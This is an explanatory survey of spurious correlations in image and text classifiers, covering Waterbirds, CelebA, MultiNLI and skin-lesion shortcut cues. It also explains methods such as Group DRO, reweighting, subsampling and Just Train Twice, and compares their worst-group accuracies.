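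Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, pasted patches into 361 malignant test images. The share that their classifier recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. They also used an image-completion network to replace the patches in benign images with artificial skin. The share correctly classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, so the classifier still recognised most of those lesions as benign without the patches.

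The larger drop may not be due to the learned correlation alone. Nauta and colleagues retrained the classifier on images with every patch filled in, so it could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Inserting patches still lowered its detection of malignant lesions from 83.9% to 51.2%. Filling the same areas with artificial skin did not cause a similar drop, so the patches were not merely covering useful parts of the image. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier may have reacted unpredictably to objects it had never seen. The original classifier had seen thousands of patches, so subtracting the retrained classifier's drop from the original's would not isolate the effect of the correlation.

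*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) supports this with a later experiment in which researchers gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images. Networks reacted most strongly if half of the harmless moles in their training data had patches beside them. But networks trained only on ImageNet also reacted more than networks trained on patch-free skin images, so some sensitivity to bright patches can exist before any training on skin images.

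Rulers may instead be a cue for malignancy. They appear more often beside malignant lesions, and in a few of Nauta and colleagues' images, painting over the ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of cancer.

### Texture and wording

Unlike a tag or a background, texture is a cue that belongs to the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely on texture more than people do. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. Human participants and four ImageNet-trained networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

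| | Shape chosen | Texture chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages cover only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A substantial share matched neither, because many of the generated images were hard for both people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues chose source images that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks' choices do not reflect an inability to recognise the original objects.

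A network can classify many ImageNet images without learning overall shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could combine information only within areas of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A standard ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data. Whether to call it spurious depends on the designer's aim. Skin texture is good evidence of an elephant in almost every photograph, but it is unreliable if the classifier must also recognise drawings or statues.

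In text, the corresponding cues are habits of wording. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI and MultiNLI. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, where guessing gives about a third, even though the labels describe how the second sentence relates to the first. Negation words are too rare in MultiNLI to explain this accuracy, so the crowd workers must have left other cues. For example, entailed sentences often used general words such as "outdoors".

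If a classifier given only one of the two sentences can predict the label better than chance, the dataset contains a cue, but models given both sentences may not depend on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested such models on the pairs their simple classifier had got wrong, and found that accuracy was clearly lower. This suggests that the models rely on the cue but does not prove it, because those pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

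*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test set to expose a cue that requires both sentences. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, answered "entailment" for most pairs with this overlap, so it did very well on the half of HANS where that answer is right and very badly on the other half. RoBERTa-large did better in the later test by Joshi and colleagues, but was still far less accurate on such pairs than on ordinary data.

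### Social attributes

The clearest text case involving a social attribute is the scoring of online comments for toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. By Bayes' rule,

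P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) · P(toxic) / P("gay") = 6 · P(toxic)

so a comment containing the word was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. People were using it as an insult, and the data had too few ordinary uses to balance this.

Dixon and colleagues tested the classifier on sentences made from templates, changing only the identity term. Harmless sentences received higher toxicity scores when they contained certain terms. Changing the term should not change the label of a harmless sentence, so a changed score is direct evidence of a fault. However, the template sentences are short and artificial, so the size of the effect may be different on real comments.

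Social attributes in images are harder to test this way. In the CelebA benchmark, hair colour is correlated with sex, but no single region of a photograph shows the person's sex. Changing only that attribute would mean altering the face, the hairstyle and often the clothing, and these edits might also change the hair colour.

### Which cues occupy a separable part of the input

Some of these cues are easier to remove than others, even when they have the same kind of source. A copyright tag and a hospital's imaging style are both artefacts of data collection, but an editor can cover the tag with a few pixels and cannot cut the imaging style out of the image.

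| Cue | Source | Place in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery behind an object | Context | Its own pixels |
| Tag on horse photographs | Collection | Its own pixels, near one corner |
| Patch beside a skin lesion | Collection | Its own pixels, as a rule |
| Hospital that took an X-ray | Collection | A token, plus most of the remaining image |
| Texture | Surface form | The same pixels as the object |
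| Negation | Surface form | Its own words, which also carry meaning |
| Word overlap | Surface form | A relation between two sentences |
| Identity term | Social attribute | Its own words |
| Sex of a person in a portrait | Social attribute | Face, hair and clothing together |

When the cue occupies a distinct region of an image, a developer can paint over it, swap it between classes, or penalise the network for using that region. Each method requires someone to locate the cue, and covering it can introduce a new artefact. Nauta and colleagues suggested that a classifier might learn to recognise the artificial skin painted over the cue, although they found little sign of this. Word overlap cannot be covered in the same way, but a developer can add examples in which it does not indicate entailment, change the loss, or try to remove the cue from the network's representation.

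Deleting identity terms removes information that a toxicity classifier needs, because an insult aimed at a group may be unrecognisable without the group's name. Deleting negation also removes information that a classifier needs.

A cue that occupies its own part of the input may also be easier to find inside the network. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) approximated each activation of a trained network as a weighted sum of ten "concept" vectors, with no negative weights. They report that on Waterbirds, at least one concept reliably responded mainly to the background. The concepts their method flagged as spurious had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background labels. On CelebA, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the person's sex, and none exceeded 0.4.

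Vitry and colleagues suggest that their method has difficulty isolating a concept as high-level as gender, and that the scarcity of blond people in the data may make this worse. They also used different networks for the two datasets. Their result is therefore consistent with spread-out cues being harder to separate, but it does not establish that the input's layout is the reason.

### Large pretrained models

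Most of these figures come from older models trained or fine-tuned on a single dataset. Newer systems often start from much broader pretraining. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions, and developers reuse its representations for other tasks. Lapuschkin and colleagues believed that varied pretraining data protected the deep network from the horse tag. If they were right, still broader data might protect against other cues.

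*From What to How* (2025) tests WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. The researchers trained a linear classifier on its representations to separate melanoma from other lesions, then examined which components of the representation the classifier used. One component encoded a red hue, which the classifier treated as evidence against melanoma. The researchers then altered the red colouring in the test images.

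| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

After the change in colour, the classifier missed 40.1% of melanomas, up from 19.5%. The mean of its accuracies on melanomas and on other lesions fell by only about 3 points, because the same change made it better at recognising the other lesions.

Redness is also less clearly spurious than a coloured patch. When the researchers retrained the classifier to be less sensitive to the redness component, the component began to count slightly in favour of melanoma. According to *From What to How*, this could be legitimate if the colour belongs to the lesion itself. That reasoning would not apply to redness in the surrounding skin or the lighting, and a component that encodes redness in general could mix the two.

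The 20.6-point fall is smaller than the one Nauta and colleagues measured with inserted patches, but the two experiments differ in cue, data and strength of manipulation, so they cannot show whether broader pretraining reduces the problem. The new classifier was also trained on labelled skin images and could have learned to rely on redness from them, with the pretrained representation only making the colour easy to use.

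A large vision-language or language model can also classify an example from a written instruction, without any training on the dataset. It then cannot learn that dataset's peculiarities from labelled examples, though it may have learned similar associations during pretraining. The HANS results for BERT and RoBERTa come from models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and the toxicity result comes from a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, so neither reliably estimates how often a current language model would make the same mistakes when prompted for a label without fine-tuning.

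## Features a network has learned and features it uses

A classifier that labels a duck in a forest "landbird" may not have learned what ducks look like, or it may have learned to recognise them but give the trees more weight. In the first case it needs better features, while in the second a new last layer could be enough. Both cases can produce the same accuracy, so it helps to ask three questions about a feature.

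A feature is decodable if a linear probe can predict it from the representation. It is weighted if the last layer's score depends on it. It is used if changing it in the input changes the prediction. Suppose that replacing the lake behind a duck with a forest moves the representation from z to z′. The score then changes by

w · (z′ − z)

where w is the last layer's weight vector. If z and z′ differ in a consistent way, a probe can learn to tell lakes from forests. But if the difference is at right angles to w, the score stays the same, so the background is decodable without being weighted. If the score instead falls by 1 from an original value of 4, the background is weighted, but the answer is still "waterbird". The background decides the answer only if it pushes the score past zero.

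### Why training favours the cue

A network may rely on a cue because the cue carries information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the cue and its test loss, so relying on the cue can improve performance on data like the training data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also rely on cues when the core feature is enough to classify every example.

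Another reason is simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to make the best use of it. Their simplest feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs four pieces.

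Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with one simple feature and 49 5-slab features, each sufficient on its own to predict the label. To find out which features a network used, they replaced a feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen example, which broke its link with the label. Replacing the simple feature's value reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the values of all the 5-slab features at once had no effect. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the same kinds of network learned the 5-slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

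In another dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the complex features (now with seven slabs) could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy.

Shah and colleagues hypothesized that spurious cues in real data are simple too. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of simplicity bias used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a "feature". Pieces are easy to count when the feature is a single number, but it is much harder to say whether a forest is a simpler feature than a duck.

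Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) that a linear classifier can rely on a spurious cue even when the core feature is just as simple and always predicts the correct label. They studied the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, gradient descent approaches this classifier if training continues indefinitely.

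If every example has the same core value, +1 or −1 depending on its class, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example the required margin, and any weight on the cue would reduce the margin of the minority examples. But real examples vary in difficulty. Suppose the hardest majority example has a core value of only 0.1 in the direction of its class, the hardest minority example has a value of 1, and the cue is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the core feature then needs a weight of 10. One that also uses the cue needs weights of only 1.82 on the core feature and 0.82 on the cue, a combined length of about 2, so the max-margin classifier uses the cue.

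Nagarajan and colleagues expected majority groups to contain harder examples because they are larger. In experiments on images of digits and objects, they found that the weights needed to fit the data grew with the number of examples, though they did not prove why. Write r for the length of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the length needed to fit everything, using only core features in both cases. With a cue of ±1, its weight w_sp satisfies

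1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the cue's weight towards zero. When r is below 1/16, the lower bound puts the weight above 0.5. Reversing the cue then changes a score by more than 1, which is enough to misclassify a majority example whose score was exactly 1.

The length of training matters too. Early on, every example has about the same loss, so gradient descent moves the weights towards the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. If a cue of size B agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, this pushes its weight by

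pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

If a cue takes the values +B and −B and matches the label in 95% of training examples, the first gradient step from zero weights gives it a weight proportional to 0.9B. Later steps can undo this, but the gradients shrink as the examples become well classified. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's contribution, relative to that of the core feature, can fall as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the cue's relative contribution.

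Researchers separated the effect of unbalanced data from the margin effect by making two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that opposed it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the opposing copies ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

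Large networks can also memorise individual examples. On Waterbirds, a network that classified by background would have to memorise only the 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. If its version of the core feature got more than 240 images wrong, using the background would require less memorisation. Memorising those images would not help it classify new waterbirds in forests. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed in a linear model how a bias towards memorising fewer examples can make larger models worse on minority groups. In simulations and on two image datasets, it found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit the training data could raise its error on minority groups while lowering its average error. The effect depended on the relative sizes of the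 groups and on how strong the cue's signal was compared with its noise.

### Birds on a grey background

These arguments explain why a network relies on the cue, but they do not show whether it also learns the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then replacing the background in the test images with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with scenery | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
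|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any minority examples misclassified most of the birds in its worst group, but it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues left the last layer unchanged, so this result shows that the network already gave weight to the bird's features and used them once the scenery was removed, not just that those features could be decoded.

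They also found that the score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the scenery alone. A network can therefore recognise a duck against a plain grey background but misclassify it in a forest, because the score for the forest can outweigh the score for the duck.

The network in the last row of the table, whose Waterbirds training images contained no scenery, did about as badly on the complete images as the one trained with a 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently confuse a classifier that could not have learned a correlation from its Waterbirds training images, so a gap between the two columns does not by itself measure how much a network relies on a learned cue.

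Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task by having networks classify the background, with the bird as the spurious cue. With a 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when they removed the bird. With a perfect correlation, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. The background is therefore not always the easier feature, and simplicity bias alone does not explain the failures on Waterbirds.

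The features in these networks come largely from pretraining. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds validation data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned the whole network on the Waterbirds training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from random parameters instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%. They attributed this to the small size of Waterbirds. On the much larger CelebA, a new last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%.

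### Two images in one

To study feature learning without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on "Dominoes", images made of two halves. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which serves as the cue. The bottom half determines the class and shows either a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version.

When the halves always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. The networks classified the images by the digit at the top, as Shah and colleagues had found with similar images. Nothing in the training data indicated which half defined the class, because the two halves were perfectly correlated.

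Kirichenko and colleagues tested what the networks had learned with a linear probe, again fitted on balanced data. Blacking out the top half instead would have been an unfair test, because a network might treat the empty space as a 1, which usually has fewer white pixels than a 0. The probe classified the bottom half accurately in the versions with digits and clothes, but poorly in the version with vehicles. When the halves matched in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three versions.

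A control experiment weakens part of this result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks on the top halves alone, so that they never saw a 7, a coat or a truck. Probes on these networks still classified the bottom halves with accuracies of 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. When the halves were perfectly correlated, only the version with two digits clearly beat its control, with 99% accuracy. The coat and dress may have been decodable because features for telling 0 from 1 also work on clothes. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, accuracy beat the control in every version, so those networks must have learned something about the core feature.

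These experiments are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on images whose halves were perfectly correlated and tested only which features the networks used. A network can make predictions without using the bottom half and still represent that half well enough for a probe to decode it. On coloured digits, Kirichenko and colleagues found a more gradual loss. A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4% when colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images, and from 0% to 77.3% when it matched in all of them. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%, so some information about the digits was missing or hard to decode.

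### What training for the worst group changes

If standard training already learns the core feature, methods designed to avoid spurious cues may be improving something other than the learned features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on Group DRO, which trains a network to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they gave both networks a new last layer, fitted on balanced validation data, it was 91.1% with standard training and 90.0% with Group DRO.

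On six image and text datasets, none of the methods tested improved worst-group performance by more than 1–2 percentage points over standard training once every network had a new last layer. The best Group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new last layer, so their original one was already close to optimal. The one exception was a set of satellite photographs whose validation and test images came from later years than the training images, so the new layer also had to adapt to that change.

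Waterbirds alone would be weak evidence for this, because the ImageNet features already did well before any training on its images. On CelebA, the satellite photographs and a set of chest X-rays, training on the dataset did improve the features, so those comparisons are more informative. They show that Group DRO did not make the core feature easier to extract with a linear layer, though it may still have changed the representation, since it adjusts every layer of the network.

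### When the core feature is noisy

In the standard benchmarks, researchers treat the core feature as always agreeing with the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked what happens when it does not, for instance because annotators have mislabelled some of the birds. They analysed a two-layer linear network whose label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η²_core, and whose cue equals the label plus noise of variance η²_spu. The lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature the share

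α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of the weight and giving the cue the rest. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the cue noise, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If it has twice the standard deviation, the core feature gets 20%.

A new last layer can't always correct this, because the network has fewer features than the input has dimensions and may combine the two signals in one feature. Suppose one feature contains 0.2 of the core signal and 0.8 of the cue. To restore the core signal to full strength, the last layer has to multiply the feature by 5, which raises the cue's coefficient to 4. When the correlation no longer holds, the cue only adds noise. Ye, Zou and Zhang proved that if the core noise (η_core) is smaller than the cue noise (η_spu), the test error after retraining the last layer approaches at most (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) times the lowest possible error. If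 the core noise is larger, the error can be much further from the optimum.

They then flipped labels in real datasets. Starting from ImageNet-pretrained networks, they compared the accuracy of a retrained last layer before and after training the rest of the network. On a version of Dominoes, this training improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the core noise was smaller than the cue noise. At the opposite extreme, it reduced accuracy by 12 points. In Waterbirds, the background disagrees with the label in 5% of the training images. Training improved worst-group accuracy there by 1.8 points with clean labels, but reduced it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels were flipped.

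Even then, worst-group accuracy was 87.6% (across two groups, one per background type), so training had damaged the core feature without destroying it. The CelebA results fit the theory's threshold less closely. Training still helped by half a point with 10% core noise, even though the cue noise was only 6%.

To protect the core feature, Ye, Zou and Zhang compress the pretrained features, freeze them and train a second set alongside. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this raised worst-group accuracy to 92.4%. But the frozen features alone gave 93.1%, so on this dataset the method seems to help mainly by preserving features the network learned from ImageNet.

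### The order in which features are learned

A finished network does not show how the cue and the core feature affected each other during training. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked both features during training on artificial data made of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label was the product of ten values and the cue was the product of four others, so the cue was simpler by design. The two products agreed in a fraction λ of the examples.

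The network learned the cue first, which slowed its learning of the core feature. In the case λ = 0.9, a network that knows only the cue gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the examples and 0.1 on the rest. The remaining errors, which drive further learning, average 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Without a cue they would start at 0.5. In general, the cue reduces the learning signal for the core feature by a factor of

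4λ(1 − λ)

which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. The delay does not have to be permanent. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature completely even at λ = 0.99. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance.

Qiu and colleagues found that even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature considerably slowed learning of the core feature. When they tested features that a network learns in small steps, each building on the last, the network learned the cue and the core feature at the same time. Some correction methods use a network's early mistakes to identify minority examples, which assumes that the network learns the cue first. Those methods failed on such data.

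When the correlation was strong, the cue stayed in the representation and the last layer after the network had mastered the core feature. Let γ_c and γ_s be the amounts that the core feature and the cue contribute to the score for the correct class when they agree. With φ as the logistic function, the average loss is

−λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

At λ = 0.9 and γ_c = 3, the loss is lowest when γ_s is about 1.17. A minority example then has a score of 1.83, so the network still classifies it correctly, but with a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for a majority example. The cue is decodable and has nonzero weight, and it affects the network's confidence without changing the predicted class.

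Most neurons in these networks specialised in either the cue or the core feature, and retraining the last layer worked by reducing the weight on the cue neurons. The artificial data make this outcome more likely, because the two features depend on separate parts of the input. Qiu and colleagues also looked for specialisation in image networks by fitting one last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the cue. Few neurons had large weights in both. Qiu and colleagues suggested that networks might separate causally unrelated features from the start of training, but did not determine which conditions are sufficient for this separation.

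## Changing the training data or the training loss

A network that relies on the background does so because the background predicts the label in its training data. A developer can remove the benefit of relying on it by changing which examples the network sees, changing how heavily the loss weights each mistake, or adding new examples in which the background doesn't appear with its usual label.

### Dropping or weighting examples

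Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling keeps 56 from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Half the images in each class then have a water background, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird. On CelebA, subsampling keeps 5,548 of 162,770 images.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds with subsampling, even though it discards training data. Across their four datasets, a pass through the subsampled data took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for standard training.

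Weighting keeps all the examples and multiplies the loss on each one by the inverse of its group's share of the data:

w(g) = n / n(g)

| Group | Images | Weight | Weight scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 85.6 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 4.54 | 1.13 |

Each group now contributes a quarter of the total weight, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Researchers usually get the same effect by drawing examples from each group with equal probability. In a pass of 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while most landbirds on land do not appear.

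Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' best weighted network on Waterbirds stopped training after three such passes. By then it would have seen each waterbird on land about 64 times, but only about 64% of the landbirds on land. They point out that stopping early makes weighting resemble subsampling.

Developers without group labels can balance the classes instead. Subsampling Waterbirds by class keeps 1,113 birds of each type, but about 95% of each type still appears on its usual background. In tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling by class gave lower worst-group accuracy than standard training on Waterbirds (82.4% against 85.5%) and much lower on CivilComments (51.2% against 61.3%), possibly because it discards examples from groups that were already small. Weighting the classes did better than both, with 86.1% on Waterbirds and 67.5% on CivilComments.

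### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Weights based on group size assume that the small groups are the difficult ones. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead sets the weights by how badly the network is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, which they found unstable. Their version gives each group a weight q(g), with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

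1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the network's parameters in the direction that lowers ℓ, by an amount proportional to q(g).

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.1. The network gives the right class a probability of 0.20 for waterbirds on land, which is a loss of 1.6, and 0.90 for the other groups, which is a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates of every group, the weight of waterbirds on land would rise to 0.60. Once training has reduced their loss below that of another group, weight starts to shift to that group.

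The difference between the two kinds of weight is greatest on MultiNLI. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, weighting by inverse group size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below standard training at 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. The fixed weights appeared to overemphasise the rare group. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found a similar advantage for Group DRO, and suggested that balancing is too crude when the cue helps with only a small share of the data. Few MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, so discarding or neglecting most of the other pairs hurts the classifier more than removing the correlation helps it.

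Sagawa and colleagues proved that the right fixed weights can match Group DRO if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley as the parameters change. This can fail when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks. They constructed a non-convex case with two examples in which the best solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

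### When a network fits every training example

Large networks can classify every training example correctly, including the minority ones. Each group's loss, and any weighted combination of these losses, is then close to zero, so Group DRO and weighting have little further effect. The network may still rely on the background and have memorised the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues showed that the remedy is to keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Stopping training early does this, as does adding an L2 penalty, λ‖θ‖², to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Each cell of the table gives the worst-group accuracy of standard training, then that of Group DRO.

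| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9% | 41.1 / 41.1% | 65.7 / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6% | 37.8 / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0% | 25.0 / 88.3% | 66.0 / 77.7% |

When a network can't fit all its training data, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under standard training, the mistakes fall in the small groups, which is why the restrictions that helped Group DRO made standard training worse on the two image datasets. Group DRO's gains did not depend entirely on those restrictions, since it gained 17 points on Waterbirds even with the usual settings.

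Even a regularized network can do better on a small group's training examples than on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n(g) to each group's loss before choosing the group with the highest loss, where n(g) is the number of training examples in the group and C is set by trial. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only about one point.

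Subsampling depends much less on a strong penalty or early stopping. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues explain that the max-margin classifier depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, so giving examples positive weights leaves it unchanged, whereas dropping examples can move it. That result applies to linear classifiers, but their networks behaved similarly. When they considered only networks trained with a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 12 points for group weighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for group subsampling.

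### Just Train Twice

All the group-based methods so far require a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's own mistakes as a substitute. The procedure, JTT for short, is:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes T.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set E.
3. Copy each example in E until it appears λ times.
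4. Train a new network in the standard way on the enlarged data.

The second network therefore minimises

λ · Σ ℓ over the examples in E + Σ ℓ over all the others

If the first network classifies mainly by background, its mistakes will include many birds on unusual backgrounds. If it trains for too long, it learns to classify those birds correctly too, leaving the error set empty. On Waterbirds, values of T between 40 and 60 worked well.

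JTT's error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of the set. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, slightly more than half of it was waterbirds on water, whose background correctly indicates their class. These images were probably included because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT works partly by correcting the class imbalance. The choice of images within each group matters less, since replacing each copied image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

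On MultiNLI, standard training did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, which made up 1.0% of the data and 2.2% of the error set. JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points on MultiNLI, compared with 14.1 on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA.

JTT also depends on the network learning the cue before the core feature, which Qiu and colleagues found does not always happen. It still needs group labels for the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%.

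### Worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues collected results for these methods in 2022. They trained the standard networks themselves and took the figures for JTT and Group DRO from earlier papers. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had reimplemented the methods, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and chosen the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

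| Method | Figures from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Kirichenko and colleagues | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Kirichenko and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Standard training | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
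| Just Train Twice | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Group weighting | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

In the first three rows, JTT closes most of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. In the other rows, it clearly beats standard training only on CivilComments. The main change is that standard training improved, by 33 points on CelebA, so much of JTT's apparent advantage may have come from a weak baseline. Group DRO kept its advantage on MultiNLI, but on the other three datasets the two simple balancing methods matched it within the variation between runs.

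Better worst-group accuracy usually came with lower average accuracy. In the 2022 collection, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% with standard training to 93.5% with Group DRO, and on CivilComments it fell from 92.1% to 88.9%. On CelebA, JTT averaged 88.0%, more than seven points below standard training.

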